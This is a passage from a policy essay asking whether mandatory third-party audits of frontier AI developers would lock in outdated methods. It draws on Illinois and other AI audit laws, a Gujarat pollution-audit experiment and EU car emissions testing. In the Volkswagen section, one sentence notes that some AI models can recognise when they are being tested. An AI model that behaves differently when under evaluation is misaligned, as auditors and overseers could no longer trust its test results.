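Once the state had accepted a report based on the 500 questions, an auditor would also have less to explain by using them again than by trying something new. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, attribute standard contract terms partly to learning and network effects, and partly to behavioural biases and the differing interests of companies and the people who act for them. An auditor worried about blame has similar reasons to copy last year's report.

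Enforcement can narrow the options further. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* warns that the Federal Trade Commission may close off policy options by developing privacy rules one case at a time. Other laws may also come to rely on the method. Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for legal change depends significantly on how many parts of the law rely on a given approach. Illinois, for example, would find it harder to drop a test that five other states and the federal procurement rules had adopted than one that only its own auditors used.

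Some obstacles would remain even if most developers and auditors wanted to change. A firm that owned the 500 questions and sold the training would lose money if the state accepted a rival test, and would have the contacts to lobby against one. If the change needed a new law, legislators would also have to find time for it alongside the budget and whatever was in the news. They are unlikely to give priority to replacing an outdated test that has not yet led to a visible disaster.

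### A field of about six developers

Arthur assumed an unlimited supply of users who each choose once, but few companies are likely to count as large frontier developers under the Illinois law. If there are six and they choose freely in the worked example, one method gets 5 ahead only when the first five developers share a preference, which happens one time in sixteen. Chance would rarely produce lock-in in so small a field, but a mandate easily could.

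However, this lock-in would be weak. If all six developers use A and one reconsiders, only five others are using A. B then needs to improve by just over 0.5 points to attract a developer that preferred it from the start, and by just over 4.5 to attract any of the others. Six companies can also agree to switch together far more easily than thousands of typists can. Arthur noted that his results may not fully hold with a limited number of users, and that two technologies can share a market if the gains from wider use level off.

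The result changes if the bonus comes from accumulated experience instead of the number of fellow users. Each developer needs an audit every year, so the six developers' combined total would exceed 20 in the fourth year, and B would then face the higher barriers of 8 and 12 points. Shared software becomes more valuable as more companies use it, whereas an auditor's skill and a run of comparable scores grow with each completed audit. Lock-in could therefore become strong even in a very small field. But annual audits also give every developer a new chance to switch, which the users in Arthur's model never get.

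Having few auditors could also either speed up or delay the replacement of a weak method. If two or three firms audited all six developers, one firm could move half of the developers to a better test by changing its own practice, or hold them back if it had built its business on the old test.

### Who may revise the method, and how fast

P2 holds most clearly if a law names a method, or if officials treat one method as sufficient proof of compliance. P3 also requires the method to fail before anyone replaces it. Suppose a method remains valid for T years, and whoever controls it then takes another D years to replace it. If this cycle repeats, an outdated method is in force for D / (T + D) of the time. The delays in the table are invented, but the histories of car emissions tests and American auditing standards provide real ones.

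| Who may revise the method | Delay after it fails | Time outdated if methods last 1.5 years | Time outdated if methods last 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 4.5 years | 75% | 23% |
| State agency | 1 year | 40% | 6% |
| Auditor | 3 months | 14% | 2% |

A slow legislature does much less harm when a method lasts fifteen years, and a short-lived method is much less of a problem when an auditor can replace it within months. P1 therefore does not imply P3. Postponing a mandate reduces the time spent on outdated methods only if methods last longer by the time the mandate starts. Letting someone who can act faster than the legislature revise the method would help from the first year.

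The delay in replacing a failed method includes the time it takes to notice the failure. For catastrophic risks, this could be most of the delay, because incidents may be too rare to expose a useless test. Even an auditor with full freedom to change methods needs some way to tell when a test has stopped working.

Changing methods quickly also carries a risk, because an auditor free to choose a new method every year may choose an easier one to keep a client. A fixed method prevents this, so lawmakers who loosen the rules to avoid P3 may make P4 more likely. They could let auditors propose changes and require a state agency to approve or reject them within a set time, provided the agency had staff who could judge the proposals.

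An expiry date in the law would not be enough by itself. In the worked example, developers keep choosing A after the legislature repeals the law, because A's lead no longer depends on it. Arthur suggested that a central authority could pay people to explore promising but less popular technologies. For audits, a state could fund trials of a second method alongside the established one, so that auditors had some experience with it before they needed it. Arthur also warned that exploring many unknown paths has obvious costs. A state would have to choose which untested methods to fund.

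## What the frontier AI audit laws and proposals fix in their wording

The wording of a law often determines who may replace an outdated audit method. A legislature can write a test or a pass mark into the statute, or it can specify only who needs an audit, how often and from whom, and leave the method to an agency or the auditor. The truth of P2, the claim that a mandate fixes the method, depends on this choice.

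### The Illinois audit clause

Under the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the yearly audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Law firms disagree about what that includes. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general, and Cooley also says the auditor evaluates compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the audit covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks.

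DLA Piper is right, because the clause is in Section 10 and "this Section" can only mean Section 10. The duties to report safety incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers and file a yearly disclosure statement are in other sections. An auditor therefore has to check whether a developer followed its own procedure for responding to incidents, but not whether it reported them to the state within the required 72 hours.

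However, Section 10 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer announces that its new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, based on a test that its own staff consider useless. The developer may have followed its framework perfectly, but an auditor who knew what the staff thought could hardly call the statement reasonable. This clause gives the auditor a reason to ask whether a test is any good, though a cautious auditor might settle for a signed assurance from management instead.

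The Act names no audit method beyond "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier safety, but she needs no licence, and the state keeps no list of approved auditors. The developer must give her all the materials she reasonably needs, unredacted, but may make her read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Her files might then contain too little for anyone else to check her conclusions.

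The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The Act doesn't define internal controls, but accountants already have a well-developed practice for auditing them, so this part of the report is likely to look familiar to an accounting firm.

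The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can. If officials ask to see the report, they also get a version "with redactions".

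DLA Piper points out that no provision gives the state an explicit right to an unredacted copy. One clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit. Ordinarily, though, officials who want to compare auditors' methods will see only what developers leave unredacted.

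A developer faces a penalty if it fails to get the required audit, fails to publish the documents or doesn't follow its own framework. An unfavourable report does not itself bring a penalty, but the failures it describes might. Only the attorney general can sue.

### Who can change the Illinois rules

Nothing in the Act lets an agency write rules on audit methods. A separate bill with frontier audits, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, provided for rulemaking by the attorney general. Another, *SB3312*, had the same title as the enacted law and directed a state department to recommend updates to definitions and standards. Under the enacted text, the emergency management agency must report to the legislature every year from 2029. The report may recommend changes to the Act, but the legislature does not have to adopt them.

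The Act provides one way to replace the Illinois audit without a vote in Illinois. The agency can post a notice on a website designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter requirements, including third-party audits. Developers can then comply with that instead.

Only the legislature can change the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, the $500 million revenue test or the definition of catastrophic risk, by amending the Act. That definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An amendment would also be needed to extend the audit beyond compliance, so for now an auditor can't fail a developer for setting its standards too low.

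### The draft federal act

The Great American AI Act would avoid that limitation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would require each large frontier developer to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to audit it every six months, and also whenever the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked. The IVO would check compliance and also assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a developer could keep all its commitments and still fail the audit. This would make box-ticking harder, but the audit would then depend on tests of dangerous capabilities, which P1 describes as provisional.

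The draft names no test either. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, CAISI would license the IVOs and could revoke a licence for "obsolete methods". None of the other laws and proposals makes using an outdated method a reason to remove an auditor, and this provision is almost the reverse of P2. CAISI would need staff who could tell when a method had become obsolete, and for that the draft provides $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and lets CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

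Licensing might still make auditors conservative, because an IVO that could lose its whole business along with its licence may prefer a method CAISI already knows to a better one CAISI has never seen. Frequent audits would also build experience with the first method faster. In the earlier example with six developers, a rival method would face high barriers in the second year instead of the fourth. The audit provisions would expire after three years, when the six developers would have had 36 audits in total.

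This is still hypothetical, because the sponsors released the draft without formally introducing it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought it unlikely to get out of committee, and on September 10 MLex (2026) still described federal legislation as stalled. If the draft passed, it would override state laws on model development for three years, possibly including Illinois's.

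### California's registry and Virginia's study

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 regulates people who sell audits. Neither law requires anyone to have an audit.

The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO. Each applicant must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, so different IVOs could use different methods. The agency must review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and best practices change. Each IVO must also report its methodologies to the agency and the legislature every year, which would show officials how practice is changing better than the redacted reports in Illinois would.

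An earlier version of the bill would have given the state more control through a commission, which the legislature dropped. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have published two audit standards, one for minimum compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to judge methods for every industry. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks". That question is much closer to P2 than anything the trade associations argued in Illinois, because it concerns how a voluntary standard could become compulsory in practice.

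A weaker form of the Chamber's concern applies to the law as passed. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the court may consider an audit done under a standard identified through SB 813, though the audit doesn't decide the case. So companies that worry about lawsuits have a reason to choose an auditor who follows such a standard, even though they are free to choose another auditor or none.

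From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist, and their reports must describe the audit's limitations. Auditors must also tell the state the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods, but an auditor who makes no such claims does not seem to have to give the state any evidence for their methods.

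California's law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards. Other auditors have to meet the state's rules directly. This makes it easier for firms that already use accounting methods to enter the market, though it doesn't require anyone to use them.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. If so, California is setting up the institutions before the mandate, whereas Illinois began with the mandate and left the institutions to develop. Virginia's SB 384 only directs state officials to study whether a system of IVOs would work, so it sets no rules for audits.

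### New York, the European Union and a proposal to wait

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also fixes no audit method, because legislators removed its audit clause. It keeps a compute threshold and requires frontier AI frameworks much like the Illinois ones. Developers will write, publish and follow these frameworks without an auditor checking them, as they have in California since January 2026. From 2028, both states can be roughly compared with Illinois, although most of the developers will be the same companies.

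The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for external evaluations instead of compliance audits. Providers can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. If a signatory's model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, qualified independent evaluators should test it in addition to the company's own staff. The code excuses a signatory if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception addresses the shortage of auditors that worried opponents in Illinois, but it also gives companies a reason not to search hard.

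The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and doesn't require signatories to use particular tests. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, but the European Commission can change that number without a new act of the European Parliament.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed making the testing of frontier models mandatory once the testing has been shown to work. Anthropic used to be similarly cautious about timing. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company wrote in 2024 that it wasn't obvious which standards would be effective, and that the way to find out was to try a prototype. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory third-party testing for large models, with the power to block a release. Anthropic's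 accompanying proposal would start independent evaluations within six months of a law's enactment.

Waiting for proof would keep a legislature from requiring an unvalidated test, but it might make P2 more likely later. Someone would have to declare a method proven, and legislators who had waited years for that would have good reason to write that method into the law. The Illinois Act leaves the method open partly because no established method existed.

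### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on December 3.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Its minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, which the auditor might check, are not due until a month later. The company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that later date. The published commitment on audits names no method or qualification, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

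### What the texts fix

| Text and its status in December 2026 | Audit method or metric | Threshold for coverage | Interval | Who may audit | Who can revise the details without new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 | None named; "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | Yearly | Independent party with demonstrated competence | Auditors can change the method; nobody can change the threshold or interval |
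| Great American AI Act: discussion draft | None named; auditors can lose their licence for obsolete methods | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Every six months, and on request | Licensed IVO | CAISI, for licensing and standards |
| California SB 813: signed, criteria due by 2028 | None named; each IVO proposes its own | None | No audit duty | IVO designated by the state | The Government Operations Agency, for criteria |
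| California AB 1405: signed, registration required from 2029 | None named; "widely recognized industry standards", where available | None | No audit duty | Registered auditor, with a special route for accountants | The same agency, by regulation; standards bodies, for their own standards |
| Virginia SB 384: enacted | None | None | Study only | Not specified | Nothing to revise |
| New York RAISE Act: takes effect January 2027 | None | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | No audit duty | Not specified | Nothing on audits to revise |
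| EU Code of Practice: voluntary | State-of-the-art evaluations, no test named | 10²⁵ operations, under the AI Act | Depends on new models | Qualified independent evaluator | The European Commission, for the threshold |
| White House accord: voluntary, auditors due by December 31 | None named | The six signatories | Not specified | External auditor | The signatories and the administration |

None of the texts in the table specifies a test for dangerous capabilities, so P2, read literally, is false for all of them. The numbers fixed by Illinois and New York determine which companies and models the law covers, and they could become outdated even if auditors kept improving their methods.

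The compute threshold is the clearest case. It uses computation as a rough sign of how dangerous a model could be. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a model that took 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations one year could be matched the next with 0.8 × 10²⁶, and the new model would fall outside the Illinois law despite being equally dangerous. The largest developers would probably remain covered because they would also train bigger models, but their smaller models could escape the duties on frameworks and audits. The EU could lower its threshold in response, but Illinois would need a new statute to do so.

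This is an example of freezing, but it doesn't support postponing audits, because Illinois could keep the audits and let an agency adjust the number. New York and California fixed the same number in laws that require no audit.

### How the first practice could become the standard

P2 could still come true indirectly, if auditors copied the first Illinois audits until "generally accepted" came to mean whatever those audits had done.

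The phrase comes from accounting, where generally accepted auditing standards don't specify which invoices an accountant must inspect. If Illinois officials read the phrase this way, auditors will have to meet a general standard of conduct but will be free to change their tests from the first year. "Best practices" is even less restrictive, since an auditor who knows of a better method can argue that the old one is no longer best.

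But auditors also have reasons to copy one another. Without agency rules on what counts as an adequate audit, a method that drew no lawsuit in 2028 will look safer in 2029 than a new one. The maximum penalty for a first violation is small, at $1 million, or less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the Act covers. Developers may care more about the embarrassment of having officials reject an audit.

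The standards in different states could also come to refer to one another. Illinois refers auditors to best practices, and AB 1405 refers them to widely recognised standards. SB 813 directs California's agency to consider what auditors and developers already do, and to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. The agency's deadline is January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins. If one firm's approach spread in Illinois, California could recognise it because it was common, and Illinois auditors could then cite that recognition as evidence that the approach was accepted, but no official would have to establish that it detects danger. Edelman describes a similar process in which employers' own procedures became the legal standard.

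Which auditing practice spreads may depend on who gets the work. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the Illinois bill, said in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that developers could use the four largest accounting firms or members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. The accounting firms would probably bring methods for auditing internal controls, and the research organisations would bring more experience with testing models. If the accounting firms won most of the early contracts, audits could become careful document reviews that rarely question the tests themselves.

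Redaction makes it harder to predict how auditors will copy one another's methods. The Illinois reports must describe the audit's methodology, but a developer may redact parts of this description if it can justify the redactions. Rival auditors could then copy a published report's layout more easily than the work behind it. Methods might spread instead through staff who change firms, or through developers that ask a new auditor to repeat what the last one did.

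Developers' frameworks could also entrench a particular test. Suppose a company commits in its framework to running a certain test before every release, and its engineers then find a better one. If they switch without amending the framework, the company has violated it. The auditor must report the deviation if it is material, and the state could seek a penalty. But the law allows the company to amend the framework the same day, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer may be reluctant to explain the change publicly if outsiders could mistake the new test for a weaker one, but the same requirement exposes developers that really are weakening their tests.

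The indirect version of P2 is plausible, but it depends on habits that the Act permits but doesn't require. The White House accord makes it even harder to blame those habits on a mandate, because its six signatories are supposed to have auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois requires any. If those auditors settle on a common approach during 2027, developers will probably bring it to the first Illinois audits. Illinois might then give a voluntary practice more weight, but delaying the mandate wouldn't have stopped the practice from forming.

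## A randomised experiment on mandatory pollution audits

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured pollution at factories in Gujarat, India, and compared their results with auditors' reports, a direct test of P4. They found that auditors working under an ordinary mandate hid most violations. The same audit firms became much more accurate at factories where the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

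### The mandate before the experiment

The High Court of Gujarat set up India's first system of third-party environmental audits in 1996, because people thought government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, took samples of air and waste water, and reported the results in a fixed format to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. If a plant submitted no audit, the regulator could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

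Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work, although the rules looked strict. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

Plants could therefore shop around for a lenient auditor and, judging by the prices, many probably did. Plants that stayed in the ordinary system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but properly auditing a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported.

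The regulator thought the audit reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator was ignoring the reports. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the regulator to use them, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### The four changes

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, that the researchers identified as subject to audits by private firms. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reform made four changes:

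- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant no longer paid them.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

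Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The researchers didn't warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator, so these visits showed how accurate the ordinary audits were. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at plants in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% of readings falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. If the plants had been keeping their emissions just below the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. Duflo and her colleagues concluded that the auditors had made up data.

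Across all eight pollutants in the comparison, the paper's estimates imply the following rates:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 81%. Ordinary auditors hid about two-thirds of the violations, while auditors in the reformed system hid about one in seven. Some auditors in the reformed system still seem to have lowered their readings slightly, because 39% of their readings for particles in smoke were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

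The same audit firms reported differently under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the other system.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since the pollution they reported jumped when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. So the results don't show that paying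 auditors from a central fund would work by itself.

### What the plants did

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of this came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts and many of them started far above the limits. For one common measure of water pollution, the average back-check reading was 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. The limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution a great deal and still exceed it.

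The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It closed plants, or threatened to, and cut off their power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. Accurate audits might have changed little without these penalties.

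The size of the drop is less certain than the improvement in reporting. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They thought those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations. They also estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but called these figures "far from definitive".

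### Bad incentives with a mature method

The ordinary audits in Gujarat fit P4's description of ritual verification. Plants bought reports, auditors produced them and the regulator filed them, while many plants exceeded the limits. Yet the auditors had a good method. They used the same equipment and standard procedures as the colleges, and they produced much better readings once they had a reason to. Inexperience doesn't explain the poor audits either, because the system had been running for 13 years when the experiment began.

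Bad incentives can therefore turn audits into box-ticking even when the method is mature. This weakens the case for waiting for better AI tests, because a state that had them could have the same problem if it let developers choose lenient auditors. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors. It sets rules on competence and independence, but Gujarat's rules on qualifications and rotation weren't enough to keep its auditors honest.

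The experiment supports only part of Power's theory, because many auditors in Gujarat were making up numbers and his theory doesn't depend on dishonesty. It also didn't test his idea of colonisation, because the final survey measured the same pollutants as the audits. A plant might have cleaned up its waste water and become careless about something neither measured. Still, the reform shows that people can reverse at least one kind of ritual fairly quickly.

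The experiment is weaker evidence on P5, the claim that waiting is better, because both groups of plants were under a mandate and nobody compared them with similar plants that had no audits. Supporters of early mandates can point out that the mandate gave researchers a working system to test and repair. Opponents can reply that the repair came very late, since the state didn't adopt the new rules until 2015, after almost two decades of unreliable audits. The problem that lasted so long was the way plants hired auditors, which the objection leaves out by focusing on immature methods.

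### Whether the reform lasted

3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, reports that the regulator's revised rules of January 2015 included random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee, and rechecks by academic experts. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by the economists' research network J-PAL, quotes Duflo welcoming the adoption of "key components" of the tested system. Neither account mentions bonuses for accuracy. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and software picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice.

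Random assignment of auditors has lasted. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces a notice that the regulator would again assign auditors at random for 2020–21. In August 2025 the national government required random assignment across the country, but its rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) leave the amount and payment of fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that auditors won't be independent without pooled payments and strong penalties for misreporting.

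It is less clear whether the audits themselves stayed useful. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits the government, examined audit reports on 26 large industrial units in Gujarat for 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution, says only six gave the total amount of pollution a unit released into the air, and five of those six calculated it wrongly. The regulator hadn't asked the auditors for the missing figures. The state government replied that its limits apply to the concentration of pollution, not the total amount.

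CAG also found that pollution readings in the audit reports didn't match those from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. It doesn't say which readings were lower, so the mismatch doesn't show whether auditors had gone back to hiding violations. CAG concluded that the missing data, and the failure to publish the reports, defeated the "very purpose" of the scheme. The regulator had more plants to supervise than before, but the state had abolished 223 of its posts in 2018. Officials may have had too little time to read the reports, which would limit what even honest audits could accomplish.

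No one in these accounts repeated the audit experiment elsewhere, but the same economists ran a related experiment alongside it. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants, choosing the extra visits at random, and that compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had been sending its own inspectors mainly to the plants it expected to be dirtiest, and the economists estimated that these visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random inspections waste visits on clean plants, even though assigning auditors at random can keep plants from picking lenient ones.

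The economists later worked on a market in pollution permits in Surat. J-PAL reports that participating plants cut emissions by 20 to 30% compared with plants outside the market. Devices send continuous readings from each plant, which reduces the need to rely on an auditor's occasional visits.

### From factories to AI developers

The back-checks worked because smoke and waste water have physical properties that two people can measure separately. Catastrophic risk from AI mostly can't be measured this way. A second auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, or run them again. But if the tests miss the danger, both auditors could get the same wrong answer, and paying them for agreeing with each other would reward that mistake.

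This limits what better incentives can do. An honest auditor in Gujarat could spend more on sampling to find out whether a plant was breaking the law, but an honest auditor of an AI developer may have no test that would reveal whether a model is dangerous, however much she spends. P1 therefore still matters for audits that try to judge risk, but less for procedural audits like those in Illinois, where bad incentives could do much the same damage as they did in Gujarat.

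Enforcement would also differ. The Gujarat regulator could shut down a plant, and the worst polluters responded to that threat. The penalties in Illinois are small for companies as large as the frontier AI developers. A developer might care more about its reputation, but the experiment didn't test whether bad publicity would be enough to change a company's behaviour.

There are also too few developers to repeat the experiment. If the law covered six developers, a state could randomly assign three to a reformed system in only 20 ways. Even if those three all did better than the other three, a reform with no effect would produce that result one time in 20. The small number of developers might affect auditors too. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to care more about their reputation for accuracy in a concentrated market, but add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without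 oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it probably would at an AI company.

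## The history of test and audit methods fixed by law

The claim that mandates freeze weak methods (P2 and P3) concerns what happens over many years, so it needs evidence from older laws. European regulators measured cars' carbon dioxide emissions with the same laboratory test until 2017, while the gap between its results and emissions in real driving grew. American regulators took over the accounting profession's auditing standards in 2003 as a temporary measure, and some are still in force. But after about three years, they replaced a standard they had written themselves.

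### The European driving test

European regulators built their test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), from a city-driving sequence dating from about 1970 and a faster section added in the early 1990s. They originally wanted to limit pollutants such as carbon monoxide. In the laboratory, the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a set pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. The car accelerated slowly, taking 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h, and the driver left the air conditioning off. Manufacturers could also test a basic version of a model, without the heavy extras that many customers buy.

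In 2009 the European Union replaced carmakers' voluntary CO₂ commitments with binding limits on the average emissions of their new cars, and it used the NEDC to check compliance. P2 is literally true here, because the test in use when the law passed became the legal test of compliance.

Manufacturers met the 2015 target two years early by official figures, according to *From Laboratory to Road* (2015), one of a series of reports in which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official figures with fuel use on the road. The 2016 edition used data on about a million cars in seven countries and found that new cars emitted about 9% more than their official figures in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. The 2019 edition revised the series slightly, putting the gap at 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and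 Dornoff, 2026) gives a series based only on fuel logs that drivers post on a German website, in which the gap grew from 4% in 2001 to 37% in 2016.

An unrealistic test explains the gap but not why it grew so much. People can't have changed their driving enough to quadruple the gap. Manufacturers probably learned to improve their test results faster than they improved their cars. The timing fits, since the gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015, after the limits became binding, as ICCT (2016) noted. P3 and P4 are therefore hard to separate in this case. The test became outdated largely because companies were working to pass it, and they would have done the same with any replacement as soon as it was introduced.

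### Volkswagen and the new test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Some AI models can now also recognise when they are being tested. The Volkswagen scandal involved nitrogen oxides, not CO₂, and it was fraud, whereas manufacturers could widen the CO₂ gap considerably without breaking the rules.

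The scandal led European governments and independent organisations to run their own road tests of diesel cars, and *Road Tested* combines their results for 541 cars. The scandal also drew attention to the CO₂ gap, and within two weeks *Auto CO2 emissions 40% higher than claimed* (Hood, 2015) reported calls to investigate that too.

However, an international working group had finished the first version of the new test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in 2014, before the scandal. ICCT (2015) urged the EU to introduce it by 2017 and predicted that it would roughly halve the gap, but warned that it might contain new loopholes. The EU began using the WLTP for new models in September 2017 and required it for all new cars a year later, with some exceptions until 2020. The ICCT published its first report on the gap in 2012, so the EU took five or six years to act on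 the evidence.

The gap under the old test stopped growing after 2015. In *Mind the Gap 2015* (2015), the campaign group Transport & Environment had called the test "utterly discredited" and expected the gap to reach nearly 50% by 2020. Closer scrutiny may have stopped the growth, or manufacturers may have run out of easy ways to improve their results.

The switch also gave manufacturers a way to get easier targets by reporting high WLTP results in 2020, because the EU planned to set its later targets as percentage cuts from each company's results that year. In *Ending the cheating and collusion*, T&E accused the industry of planning to test cars both ways, getting low figures from the old test for the current limit and high ones from the new test for the baseline. T&E estimated that inflating the baseline by 10 grams per kilometre would eliminate more than half of the fuel savings the rules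 promised by 2025.

### What the fuel meters show

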